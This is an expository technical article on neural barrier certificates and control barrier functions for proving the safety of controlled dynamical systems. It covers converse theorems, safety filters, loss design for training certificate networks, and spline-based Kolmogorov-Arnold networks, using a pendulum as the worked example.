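A function B that fails the ordinary condition can still prove safety with k = 2. Suppose each step turns the state by a quarter circle and shrinks it by a fifth, so that (x1, x2) becomes (−0.8x2, 0.8x1), and take B = x1² + 2x2² − 1. From (1, 0), where B = 0, the next state is (0, 0.8), where B = 0.28, so the ordinary condition fails. One step later the state is (−0.64, 0) and B is −0.59. With k = 2 and ε = 0.4, all the conditions on the motion hold, so this B proves safety for any unsafe set on which it exceeds 0.4. The drawback is that the checking program must handle a formula with f applied twice, and the formula gets longer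 as k grows.

### Does every safe system have a certificate?

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if it has a k-inductive certificate, in a slightly different form from the one above. For k = 1, B can be 0 at every state that a safe system can reach from the initial set and 1 everywhere else. A step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, so B stays at 0. B does not have to be continuous. But writing down this B requires knowing the reachable set, which barrier methods were meant to avoid computing.

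In continuous time B has to be differentiable, and whether a safe system has a certificate depends on the version of the flow condition. A system that never moves (x' = 0) is safe if it starts between −1 and 0 and the unsafe set lies between 1 and 2. Any continuous B that separates the two sets must equal 0 somewhere between them. The strict version requires a negative Lie derivative there, but the Lie derivative is 0, so no strict certificate exists. The convex version accepts B = x − 0.5.

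Prajna and Rantzer proved a converse for the convex version when the initial set, unsafe set and domain are closed and bounded. Their theorem assumes that some function has a strictly negative Lie derivative throughout the domain. This holds, for example, if every trajectory eventually leaves a neighbourhood of the domain. It fails if the domain contains a resting state, because every function has Lie derivative 0 there. They suggest removing a region around the resting state, but that region must not touch the initial set. The pendulum's upright resting state lies in the middle of its initial set, so the theorem does not cover the pendulum.

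*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves a converse for the strict version. A strict certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, the vector field is smooth, the safe states form a bounded set, and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges. The key assumption is robust safety, which means that for some ε > 0, the system stays safe even if its velocity differs from the vector field by up to ε at every moment. The stationary point is safe but not robustly safe, since the slightest steady drift can carry it from 0 to 1.

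The certificate is constructed from V, the set of all states that the system can reach from the initial set with the help of deviations up to ε. A trajectory without deviations can cross the edge of V only once. If it crossed twice, a small deviation could carry the state out of V, contradicting the definition of V. Near the edge, a function can therefore be defined whose value at a state outside V is the time its trajectory still needs to reach the edge, and whose value at a state inside V is the negative of the time since its trajectory crossed. This function falls at a rate of exactly 1 along every trajectory. Ratschan smooths it and extends it to all states.

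*A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) drops some of these assumptions. It allows an unbounded safe region, a vector field that is only continuous, and several trajectories from one starting state. Requiring only continuity matters for learned controllers because ReLU networks are continuous but not smooth. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) shows that, under mild assumptions, a robustly safe system has a barrier in the form of a Lyapunov function. This function establishes stability around the whole set of reachable states, so the method used to build the pendulum's barrier by hand generalises when that set replaces the resting point.

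None of these theorems limits how complicated B may have to be. A robustly safe pendulum controller has a certificate, but it may not be a polynomial of degree 4 or a network with ten neurons.

### Control barrier functions

All four versions test a closed-loop system, in which the controller already determines u. A control barrier function leaves u free to be chosen. If the equations of motion are written as x' = f(x) + g(x)u, which for the pendulum means f = (x2, 9.8 sin(x1)) and g = (0, 1), then the rate of change of B is L_f B + L_g B · u, where L_f B is the gradient of B times f and L_g B is the gradient times g.

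Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give a definition with limits on the input. With the sign of B turned round to match the convention here, B is a control barrier function if every state with B ≤ 0 is a safe state, and at each of these states some admissible u satisfies

L_f B + L_g B · u ≤ α(−B)

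Here α is an extended class-K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. The right-hand side limits how fast B may rise. This limit is large far inside the safe side, where −B is large, and falls to 0 at the boundary. The simplest choice is α(s) = κs with a rate constant κ > 0, which gives the exponential version with λ = −κ, imposed only where B ≤ 0.

On the boundary, this definition requires only a non-strict inequality, so it has the same problem with x³. Take x' = 1 with no effective input, B = x³ and α(s) = 3s^(2/3) for s ≥ 0. At every x ≤ 0 both sides of the inequality equal 3x², so B meets the definition even though the point moves straight out of the safe side. Vertovec and colleagues quote a theorem that a control barrier function makes its safe side control invariant, meaning that some input signal can always keep the state there. This example shows that the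 theorem needs an extra assumption. One option is to assume a nonzero gradient on the boundary and a Lipschitz controller that meets the inequality. Another is to impose the inequality just outside the boundary as well, because B would then have to fall wherever it was slightly positive. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check by computer uses α(s) = κs with κ constant, which rules out this example because 3x² exceeds κ|x|³ near 0.

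Nagumo's paper contains the general argument behind such speed limits. Suppose the rate of change of B is at most F(B) at every state, for some function F of one variable. If every solution of y' = F(y) that starts at or below 0 stays at or below 0, then B also stays at or below 0 whenever it starts there. The exponential version is the case F(y) = λy. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) derives control barrier functions from this comparison inside a formal logic.

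### The safety filter

A control barrier function can correct a learned controller while it runs. At each moment the network proposes an input u0, and a program called a safety filter replaces it with the closest admissible input u that satisfies the inequality. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as minimising the squared difference between u and u0. The inequality is linear in u, so for smooth B the problem is small enough to solve in real time, and if u is a single number, solving it takes one division.

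In this example, the hand-built elliptical barrier is B = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² − 0.19, the rate constant is 1, and the state is (0.3, 0.1), where the rod leans 17 degrees and is still falling. The network's proposed control is u0 = 0.

1. B = 0.135 + 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.19 = −0.015, so the state is just inside the boundary.
2. The gradient is (3x1 + x2, x1 + 2x2) = (1, 0.5).
3. L_f B = 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 9.8 sin(0.3) = 1.548, and L_g B = 0.5.
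4. The inequality is 1.548 + 0.5u ≤ 0.015, so u can be at most −3.07.

The filter replaces the network's output of 0 with −3.07. Without the correction, B would rise at 1.548 per second from 0.015 below its boundary value, and the state would cross the boundary in about a hundredth of a second. If the network had output −3.30, the value the hand-written rule gives at this state, the filter would not have changed it.

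The rate constant κ determines how early the filter intervenes. At the same state, the filter needs only −2.80 with κ = 10 and only −0.10 with κ = 100. A large κ lets the network act without correction for longer, but the filter then has to brake harder near the boundary.

At some states the input has no effect on the rate of change of B, so the filter cannot help. For the ellipse, these states lie on the line x1 + 2x2 = 0, where L_g B is 0. There L_f B equals −5x2², which is never positive, so the inequality holds for any input. A candidate that violates the inequality at such a state is not a control barrier function, however strong the motor is.

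### What a limited motor can hold

A real motor has limited torque, so there may be no admissible input that satisfies the inequality. Holding the pendulum still at 30 degrees takes an input of 9.8 sin(30°) = 4.9 radians per second squared. If the limit is 4, a pendulum at rest at that angle falls whatever the controller does, so no control barrier function can have that state on its safe side. A limit of 10 is enough to hold the pendulum still at any angle, since the acceleration due to gravity is at most 9.8.

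Even an unlimited motor cannot make the whole 30-degree box invariant. If the rod is at 30 degrees and still moving outward, it leaves the box at once, because x1' = x2 contains no u. The safe side of a control barrier function must therefore exclude the permitted states from which no input can keep the rod in the box.

For the ellipse, the hardest states on the boundary are close to the one where the rod stands still at 20.4 degrees. Holding it there takes an input of 3.41, so a motor limit of 3.5 is enough but a limit of 3 is not. Shrinking the ellipse doesn't make a limit of 3 sufficient, because even the smallest version that still covers the initial box, with 0.1536 in place of 0.19, has a resting state on its boundary that takes 3.08 to hold. A differently shaped B might still work with a limit of 3.

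The check for a candidate has to include the input limits. This is easy because the inequality is linear in u, so the best input is always at one end of its range. If the motor can supply up to M in either direction, the condition becomes L_f B − M|L_g B| ≤ α(−B), which no longer contains u. Vertovec and colleagues check a condition of this kind at every state on the safe side, and also check that no unsafe state has B ≤ 0.

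### One proved controller or any filtered controller

A barrier certificate covers one particular network, which then runs as it is, with no extra computation.

With a control barrier function, the proof involves B and the machine but not the network, so the filter can sit behind any controller, including one that is untrained or too large to analyse. But the filter has to run at every moment, and it needs f, g and the current state to compute its correction. It also changes what the controller does, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance behind the filter.

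A proof for one controller often also provides a filter for others. Suppose B meets the strict version under a continuous controller that respects the motor's limits, and the safe side is closed and bounded. Then the Lie derivative is negative near the boundary. Further in, −B stays above some positive number and the Lie derivative stays below some maximum, so a large enough κ satisfies the inequality everywhere. The original controller therefore supplies an admissible input at each state, and the same B can be used to filter a different network.

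The terminology does not follow this division cleanly. Fossil 2.0 trains a controller and a certificate together and proves the resulting closed-loop system correct. Edwards and colleagues do not call the results "control certificates", because they reserve that term for functions which prove that a suitable input exists at each state and leave the choice of input to a later optimisation. By their usage, the "control" in "control barrier certificate" applies to control barrier functions. Other papers, including the 2020 work that first trained a barrier and a controller together, concern one B paired with one fixed controller, as in Fossil.

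## How is a neural network trained to meet the conditions?

The hand-built pendulum certificate came from choosing four numbers, p, q, r and c, so that three inequalities held. Training chooses the weights of a network for the same purpose. A program measures how much the current weights violate the inequalities at many sample states and adds the violations into one number, the loss. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

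Zhao and colleagues built this procedure into their 2020 tool nncontroller. Most later methods follow the same outline but change how the loss is computed or how the weights are adjusted.

### Two small networks

The controller and the barrier in nncontroller each have one layer of neurons between their inputs and their output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the angle and the velocity, adds a constant, and applies a fixed curve called the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results plus another constant. The controller has five neurons and the barrier has ten, so for the pendulum the controller has 21 adjustable numbers and the barrier has 41.

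The controller uses ReLU, and the barrier uses the smooth version given earlier, which Zhao and colleagues call Bent-ReLU. They chose these activations with the later proof in mind. Bent-ReLU returns 0.01 at an input of 0, 0.101 at 0.1 and 0.001 at −0.1, so it differs noticeably from ReLU only near 0. Its slope climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as the input goes from −0.027 to 0.027. Because these slopes enter the gradient of B, the gradient can change sharply over a short distance, which can make the proof harder. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, in every layer of its barrier.

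### One penalty for each condition

The sample states come from a grid laid over each of the three sets. For the car that follows a line, the grid over the domain has 256 by 256 points, or 65,536. No simulation is necessary, because the only information the Lie derivative requires about the system's motion is the state's rate of change, which the equations of motion give directly. The amount of computation grows quickly as variables are added, since a system with three variables needs 16.8 million points at 256 per variable.

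If the system's equations are unknown, the samples have to come from measurements. *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems* (Anand and Zamani, 2023) trains barrier and controller networks from such data. Wooding and colleagues work in discrete time and use triples made up of a state, the state one step later, and the state k steps later.

Each condition has its own penalty, built from ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0:

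- At a sample in the initial set, the penalty is ReLU(B + ε1).
- At a sample in the unsafe set, it is ReLU(−B + ε2).
- At a sample in the domain where B lies between −ε4 and ε4, it is ReLU(Lie derivative of B + ε3).

The loss is a weighted sum of all the penalties. This kind of penalty is often called a hinge because its graph is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. The tolerances ε1, ε2 and ε3 can be zero.

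For the candidate B = x1² + x2² − 0.05 with all tolerances at 0, the value at the corner of the initial box, where both variables are π/15, is 0.0877 − 0.05 = 0.038. B must be at most 0 there, so the penalty is 0.038. The disc where B ≤ 0 covers about 86 percent of the initial box, so the whole initial-set penalty comes from samples outside the disc, near the box's four corners. On the unsafe frame B is at least 0.22, so the penalty there is 0.

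### The belt around the zero level set

The flow condition applies where B = 0, but grid points almost never fall exactly there. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply the penalty in a narrow belt of half-width ε4 around the zero level set. When ε4 is 0.01, about 1,500 of the 65,536 grid points over the pendulum's domain lie in the belt around the hand-built ellipse.

The belt's width is measured in values of B, so its width in the state space depends on how steep B is. Multiplying the ellipse's B by 100 doesn't move its zero level set, but it leaves only about 15 grid points in the belt. Dividing B by 200 makes the belt cover the whole domain, and the flow penalty then tests the more demanding convex version. The same ε4 can therefore give too few samples for one candidate and too strict a test for another.

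### Changing the weights

The program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A number called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments.

Suppose the disc is B = a(x1² + x2²) − c, with a = 1 and c = 0.05, and the only sample is the corner of the initial box. The penalty is the value of B at that corner, 0.0877a − c, so its slope is 0.0877 in a and −1 in c. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers a to 0.991 and raises c to 0.15. B at the corner is then −0.063, so the penalty is 0. B is still at least 0.12 on the unsafe frame.

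The flow penalty depends on both networks because the controller's output is part of the vector field. At the state (0.3, 0.1), the Lie derivative of the ellipse is 1.548 + 0.5u. B is −0.015 there, so the state is in the belt if ε4 is 0.02 but not if it is 0.01. With ε4 = 0.02 and u = 0, the penalty is 1.548. Training lowers it by making the controller's output more negative and reshaping B at the same time.

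At some states, only a change to B can help meet the condition. When the rod is momentarily still, x2 is 0, and the Lie derivative of any disc-shaped B is 0 whatever the controller does. The strict condition fails there, but with ε3 = 0 the penalty is also 0. With ε3 = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01. No change to the controller reduces it, but adding a small positive multiple of x1x2 to B does, provided that the controller pushes the rod back towards upright. This turns the disc into a tilted ellipse like the one found by hand.

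nncontroller divides the samples into 4,096 batches and updates the weights after each one. A pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training stops when an epoch ends with every penalty at 0. If that doesn't happen within 100 epochs for the problems with two variables, or 200 for those with three, the tool starts again from new random weights, up to five times. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one of five training runs on the pendulum needed a restart. On an abstract system with three variables, one run needed three.

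### Why zero loss on samples is not a proof

A loss of 0 means that no sample is penalized, but between samples B could still have the wrong sign or its Lie derivative could be positive. With zero tolerances, a sample can also violate a condition without being penalized, because the loss allows B = 0 on the unsafe set and a Lie derivative of 0 on the boundary, where the conditions require strict inequalities.

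*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* first defines a loss as the worst violation of the conditions over each whole set, so a loss of 0 proves that they hold between samples too. Finding the worst violation is itself a hard optimisation problem, so the method trains on the average over samples instead. That average can be 0 even when the original loss is not.

Tolerances partly make up for checking the conditions only at samples. Suppose the grid on the initial box has a spacing of 0.006 and includes the edges. Every state in the box is then within 0.0043 of a sample. The ellipse's B changes by at most 1.05 per unit of distance there, so between samples it can exceed its value at the nearest sample by at most 0.0045. With ε1 = 0.005, zero penalty on the grid would prove the condition on the initial set. This proof requires a bound on how fast B changes, which is easy to get for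 a quadratic and harder for a network. The flow condition would also require a bound on how fast the gradient of B changes, and Bent-ReLU allows the gradient to change quickly.

Zhao and colleagues pass the trained pair to a solver that covers all states, a step described in the section on proof. They choose the tolerances in two stages, because small ones make training faster and large ones make the proof easier. Pre-training starts with ε1, ε2 and ε3 at 0. If the solver cannot prove the result, they raise the tolerances gradually and continue training from the existing weights. For the car, the first pair had zero loss and failed the proof, and raising ε3 to 0.01 was enough. The pairs that passed had these settings:

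| Problem | ε1 (initial set) | ε2 (unsafe set) | ε3 (flow) | ε4 (belt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a line | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Oscillator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Abstract system, three variables | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The oscillator passed with its pre-training settings unchanged, so zero tolerances are sometimes enough.

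With positive tolerances, a loss of 0 isn't necessary for a valid certificate either. The hand-built ellipse has B = −0.0365 at the worst corner of the initial box, so with ε1 = 0.05 that corner gets a penalty of 0.0135 even though the condition holds. Wooding and colleagues report that their loss does not always reach 0, and that training under stricter conditions than necessary can still produce a valid function.

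### A margin in the angle

A larger ε3 does not always help the proof. The solver uses a piecewise linear approximation of Bent-ReLU, which introduces an error in the gradient of B. Suppose the gradient at some boundary state is (1, 0) and the vector field is (−1, 10), so the Lie derivative is −1. If the second entry of the gradient is uncertain by 0.15, the Lie derivative could be anywhere from −2.5 to 0.5, and the solver cannot prove that it is negative. With a vector field of (−1, 0), the same uncertainty has no effect on the Lie derivative.

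The two cases differ in the angle between the gradient and the vector field, which is 95.7 degrees in one and 180 degrees in the other. When the motion is fast, an angle just over 90 degrees gives a strongly negative Lie derivative, but a small error can make it positive.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the normalised Lie derivative:

ReLU(Lie derivative / (length of gradient × length of vector field) + ε5)

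The fraction is the cosine of the angle. If it is at most −ε5, a gradient error shorter than ε5 times the gradient's length can't change the sign of the Lie derivative. The bicycle's networks passed the proof with ε5 = 0.35, which allows for a gradient error of up to 35 percent at the samples. Scaling B up can satisfy the penalty with ε3, because the Lie derivative grows by the same factor, but it can't satisfy this penalty, because the scale cancels out of the fraction.

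Only the two problems with three variables used the extra term. The pendulum did not need it.

### Stability and motor limits

The loss described so far rewards only safety. In a simulation of 60 time units, the first controller proved safe for the car kept it within the permitted distance of 5 from the line, but the car ended up far from the line. Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies.

They first raised ε2 to 0.8, so that B had to reach at least 0.8 at the unsafe samples. The new controller kept the car closer to the line, but the distance still settled above 0.5.

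Zhao and colleagues then added two penalties on the speed of the closed-loop system, meaning the length of its vector field. One penalizes speeds above ε8 at the target state. The other penalizes speeds below ε6 at samples further than ε7 from the target, so that the system does not come to rest there. With ε6 = 0.05, ε7 = 0.1 and ε8 = 0.001, the simulated car settled on the line. A smaller ε7 made it settle sooner but overshoot more. By adjusting ε6 and ε7, they obtained controllers that performed about as well as a linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that balances deviation from the target against control effort.

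The system may not settle even if both speed penalties are 0. Without its brake term, the hand-written pendulum rule gives the closed-loop system x1' = x2 and x2' = −x1, and the state circles the target forever. The speed equals the distance from the target, so it is 0 at the target and more than 0.1 at any distance greater than 0.1, which makes both penalties 0. Zhao and colleagues did not use these penalties for the pendulum networks they proved safe.

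A real motor also has limits. To keep the controller's output between −c and c, Zhao and colleagues apply the clipping function Hardtanh, which consists of straight pieces and so is easy for a solver to handle. They trained a controller for the car with c = 3. Where the output is at its limit, a small change in the controller's weights has no effect on it, so training can reduce a flow penalty at that state only by changing the barrier.

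### When the penalties stop acting

A hinge penalty has a slope of 0 wherever the condition already holds, so it does nothing to keep the condition satisfied. This is harmless if the loss contains only hinges, because training stops once they are all 0. It becomes a problem if the loss also includes a term that never reaches 0, such as one for fitting data or reducing energy use. That term keeps changing the weights, and the hinge penalty takes effect only after a violation has appeared.

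In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) call this constraint drift and propose a second network to prevent it. Each condition can be written as a quantity C that must not be negative. For the flow condition, C is minus the Lie derivative. The second network, the slack variable, outputs a target s for C at each state, and its output layer keeps s positive. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between C and s. If C is 0.02 at some state and s is 0.05, a hinge without a tolerance has no slope, while the squared difference still pushes C upwards. The slack network is too small to match C exactly, so a difference usually remains and the push continues.

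They tested the idea by fitting a curve that had to rise everywhere to noisy data whose underlying curve dipped slightly in the middle. After training, they checked the slope at 10,000 points. They found no violations in 2 of 100 runs with the hinge penalty, 73 with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of each penalty during training, and all 100 with the slack network. The slack network fitted the data slightly less well than the hinge penalty, with an average error of 0.096 against 0.092.

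The result was different on a barrier problem with fixed equations and no data to fit, taken from the collection that accompanies Fossil. The hinge penalty met the conditions on the grid within about 2,000 steps, after which the weights stopped changing. The slack network worked only with sine activations and 8, 16 or 32 neurons per layer, and it failed at every size with tanh. For certificates, this evidence favours the plain hinge unless the loss also contains a competing goal. nncontroller's stability terms are hinges too, so they can all reach 0 together with the safety penalties. Neither the hinge nor the slack network proves that the conditions hold between grid points.

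*On Choice of Loss Functions for Neural Control Barrier Certificates* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2026) is a full paper on the choice of penalty.

### A loss computed on whole sets

Kranzlmüller and colleagues cover the states between samples by computing the penalties on sets of states. Their loss uses bounds that hold for every state in a set, so a loss of 0 proves all three conditions without a separate proof.

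Interval arithmetic, for example, finds a lower bound on B over a region by adding the smallest values that its terms can take there. One case is the ellipse B = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² − 0.19 on the part of the unsafe frame where the angle is between 30 and 45 degrees and the velocity is within ±45 degrees per second. The smallest values of the first three terms are 0.411, −0.617 and 0, so the bound is −0.40 and the penalty is 0.40, even though B is at least 0.15 there. The bound is too low because no single state gives all three terms their smallest values. If the region is cut into 32 boxes, 4 along the angle and 8 along the velocity, the bound is at least 0.028 in every box. The penalty is then 0, which proves the condition on that part of the frame.

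Kranzlmüller and colleagues use zonotopes in place of boxes. A zonotope consists of a centre point and a list of directions, along each of which a state may move by a limited amount. It can be tilted, so it keeps track of some of the links between variables that a box loses. A layer of weights turns one zonotope exactly into another, and an activation function adds some excess. Each training step then does the following:

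1. Enclose the values of B on the unsafe set, and penalise the lower bound if it is not positive.
2. Enclose the values of B on the initial set, and penalise the upper bound if it is above 0.
3. Split the domain repeatedly and discard every piece where the bounds show that B cannot be 0. The remaining pieces cover the zero level set.
4. On each remaining piece, enclose the gradient of B and the vector field, multiply the two enclosures, and penalise the upper bound of the product if it is not negative.
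5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the penalties.

Step 3 replaces the belt. The pieces cover every state where B = 0, however steep B is. The program recomputes them at each training step because this set moves as the weights change. The computation per training step grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

With a suitable network and enough splitting for each problem, the method produced a valid certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 test problems, which had two to nine variables. On a polynomial system with three variables, a network with eight hidden neurons failed in all ten runs with one round of splitting and succeeded in all ten with two. On a system with an exponential term, a network with two hidden layers went from no successes to nine in ten. Larger networks sometimes did worse, as on a linear system with four variables, where the simplest network always succeeded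 and the two larger ones succeeded in 30 to 90 percent of runs. The test problems had fixed equations with no controller to train, and none was a pendulum.

Alavi and colleagues get a similar guarantee by training monotone networks, whose output never falls when an input rises. Such a network takes its largest value over a box at the upper corner, so one evaluation there bounds it on the whole box. For the discrete-time systems they consider, they prove that a monotone network with zero loss is a valid certificate. They also suggest training on a smoother loss and using the original one only to decide when to stop.

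### Adjusting only the last layer

If a proof fails, nncontroller raises the tolerances and trains further, while other tools add the violating state to the training samples. Neither procedure is certain to end. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) guarantees termination by freezing most of the network after the initial training and adjusting only the last layer. The method works in discrete time with a given controller.

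The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons plus a constant. At a given state, the values of those neurons are fixed, so each condition is a linear inequality in the last layer's weights. The weights that satisfy the conditions at every state therefore form a convex set.

Fitting the hand-built ellipse when only its constant c is unknown is a one-dimensional version of the search. It can start with c anywhere between 0 and 1. As before, only the initial and unsafe sets limit c.

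1. Try the midpoint, c = 0.5. A check finds an unsafe state where the quadratic part is 0.2285, so c must be below 0.2285.
2. Try the new midpoint, c = 0.114. The check finds a corner of the initial box where the quadratic part is 0.1535, so c must be at least 0.1535.
3. Try c = 0.191, the midpoint of what remains. The check finds no violation, and the search ends.

With many weights, the search tries a suitably chosen central point of the remaining region instead of the midpoint. Each violating state cuts the region down. If the valid weights occupy any volume, the search must find one of them after finitely many cuts. If the region becomes empty, no last layer works for this network, and the earlier layers need retraining. The guarantee covers only the search over the last layer, so the alternation between retraining and searching may never end.

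The cuts require a convex condition, and the strict flow condition isn't convex. Chen and colleagues instead impose B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x) over the whole domain, where f(x) is the next state and γ ≥ 0 is a constant. A badly chosen γ can rule out every certificate, so they replace the single function B with a list of functions and γ with a matrix A of non-negative numbers. Each function's value at the next state must be at most a weighted sum of all the functions' current values, with the weights given by a row of A. If all the functions start at or below 0, they stay there. One chosen function must be positive on the unsafe set.

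Suppose a point's position x1 increases by its velocity x2 at each step and the velocity never changes. The point starts at position 1 or below with a velocity of 0 or below, and the unsafe set begins at position 2. The functions x1 − 1 and x2 together prove safety, since the next value of x1 − 1 is the sum of their current values and x2 stays the same. For the same system with other initial and unsafe sets, Chen and colleagues show that two linear functions suffice where a single function must be at least quadratic. They train A along with the network, then freeze A and adjust the last layer. In their experiments on problems of different sizes, with two verification programs, adjusting the last layer raised the success rate and shortened run times.

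## What changes when the candidate is built from splines?

Training sets the weights of an ordinary network, but its designer picks the activation function in advance, and every neuron in a layer uses the same one. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) instead learns its activation functions, usually as splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Learning these functions makes a small network more flexible, but proving anything about splines is awkward, and the methods that use them differ mainly in how they handle this difficulty.

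### B-splines

The places where the pieces of a spline meet are its knots, and the highest power in the pieces is its degree. Any spline is a weighted sum of standard bumps called B-splines, and a recursion builds the bumps. Suppose the knots are the whole numbers, and let S(i, k) be the bump of degree k that starts at knot i. S(i, 0) is 1 between i and i + 1 and 0 elsewhere. Each further degree blends two neighbouring bumps of the degree below:

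S(i, k) = (x − i)/k · S(i, k − 1) + (i + k + 1 − x)/k · S(i + 1, k − 1)

Every step makes the bump smoother and one interval wider. The bumps that start at 0 look like this:

| Degree | Nonzero between | Values at the knots in between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 and 4 | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 |

The last row follows from the one above it. At x = 2, the quadratic bumps that start at 0 and 1 both equal 1/2, and both blending factors are 2/3, so the cubic bump equals 4/6. At x = 1, only the first quadratic bump is nonzero. It equals 1/2 and its factor is 1/3, so the cubic bump equals 1/6. A different even spacing stretches the bumps but doesn't change their values at the knots.

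A spline multiplies each bump by a coefficient and adds the results. At a knot, three cubic bumps are nonzero, with values 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, so neighbouring coefficients of 2, 5 and 11 give (2 + 20 + 11)/6 = 5.5. Between knots, four bumps overlap. The bumps add up to 1 everywhere, so the value of a cubic spline at any point is a weighted average of at most four coefficients and lies between the smallest and largest of them.

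A spline of degree k on a grid of G intervals has G + k coefficients, one for each bump that makes up the curve. Suppose the input is the pendulum's angle between −45 and 45 degrees, with G = 5 and k = 3. The knots are then 18 degrees apart. Five cubic bumps start within the range, one at the left end of each interval, and three more start to the left of the range and reach into it, for a total of eight. Changing one coefficient alters the curve over at most four intervals, or 72 degrees. By contrast, changing a weight of a ReLU neuron alters the network's output wherever that neuron is active, typically on half of the plane.

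By the standard error bound for cubic splines, eight coefficients are enough to approximate the smooth term 9.8 sin(x1) in the hand-written controller to within 0.001 over the whole 90-degree range. The hand-built ellipse tolerates a much larger controller error, 0.12.

### Learned functions on the connections

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, put a learned function of one variable on each connection of a network. The nodes only add up what arrives. Each learned function has the form

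φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · spline(x)

where training sets the weights w_b and w_s along with the spline's coefficients. The first term, a fixed smooth curve called silu, makes training easier.

The ellipse can be written exactly as a small KAN. Its formula, B = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² − 0.19, equals

B = x1² + 0.5x2² + 0.5(x1 + x2)² − 0.19

The network has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output, written [2, 2, 1]. The first hidden node adds x1² and 0.5x2², and the second adds x1 and x2. The output node adds the first sum, unchanged, to 0.5z² − 0.19, where z is the second sum. At the state (0.3, 0.1), the hidden nodes hold 0.095 and 0.4, and the output is 0.095 + 0.08 − 0.19 = −0.015, as before. All six of the network's functions are polynomials of degree 1 or 2, so cubic splines reproduce them exactly. KAN 2.0, a later version described in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold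 Networks* (2025), adds nodes that multiply, which can produce x1x2 directly.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It shows that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be built from one-variable functions and addition, using 2n + 1 hidden sums, or five for the pendulum's two variables. The theorem does not guarantee that splines will work well, because the one-variable functions can be very jagged, even fractal. Liu and colleagues expect functions met in practice to be better behaved, and they allow networks of any width and depth.

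If a function has a smooth representation of this kind, cubic splines provably approximate it with an error that shrinks like 1/G⁴, where G is the grid size. The error in the gradient, which the flow condition depends on, shrinks only like 1/G³. Doubling G thus divides the first error by about 16 and the second by about 8.

A spline covers a limited range, and the sums a network feeds into it can drift outside that range during training. The original KANs therefore move their knots from time to time to follow the inputs, as *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains. They can also switch to a finer grid partway through training by fitting a new spline to the old one, without starting over.

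### Training two KANs

KAN4CBC, the tool presented in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trains separate KANs for the barrier and the controller, both taking the state as input. For the pendulum, both have the shape [2, 5, 1], with grid size 5 and degree 3. Each network has 15 learned functions, and each function has eight spline coefficients and two weights. This gives 150 trainable parameters per network, compared with 21 for an ordinary network of the same shape.

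The loss uses the hinge penalties described earlier, with every tolerance set to 0. As printed, its flow term sums only over samples where B is exactly 0, so a literal implementation would not train the flow condition. An implementation needs either a belt like nncontroller's or a way to find neighbouring samples where B has opposite signs and evaluate the Lie derivative at the point between them where B is 0.

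The choice matters because the training set is small. For the pendulum, it has 16 samples from the initial set, 256 from the unsafe set and 1,024 from the domain. A belt of half-width 0.01 around the hand-built ellipse would contain only about 23 of the 1,024 domain samples.

### From splines to formulas

Once the loss reaches 0, KAN4CBC simplifies both networks before attempting a proof, starting with pruning. It scores each learned function by its average absolute output over the samples. A node's incoming score is the highest score among the functions that lead into it, and its outgoing score is the highest among those that lead out. The node stays only if both scores exceed a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.01 by default.

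For example, suppose the functions leading into a node score 0.4 and 0.002, and the only one leading out scores 0.006. The outgoing score is below 0.01, so pruning removes the node and its three functions. This changes B by 0.006 on average, but it may change B by more at a particular state, so a candidate with zero loss may violate a condition after pruning.

Liu and colleagues prepare a network for pruning by adding two penalties to the training loss that push unneeded functions towards 0. The loss printed in KAN4CBC has no such terms, so it does not penalize a network for using all five nodes.

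The second step replaces each remaining spline by a formula. The program or its user picks a known function f, such as a sine, a power or tanh, and fits four numbers so that

φ(x) ≈ c · f(ax + b) + d

Liu and colleagues find a and b by grid search, and c and d by linear regression. In their demonstration, they trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on data from the function exp(sin(πx) + y²), pruned four of the five hidden nodes, and replaced the three remaining splines with a sine, a square and an exponential. Training the fitted parameters further then recovered the original formula, with 3.14 in place of π.

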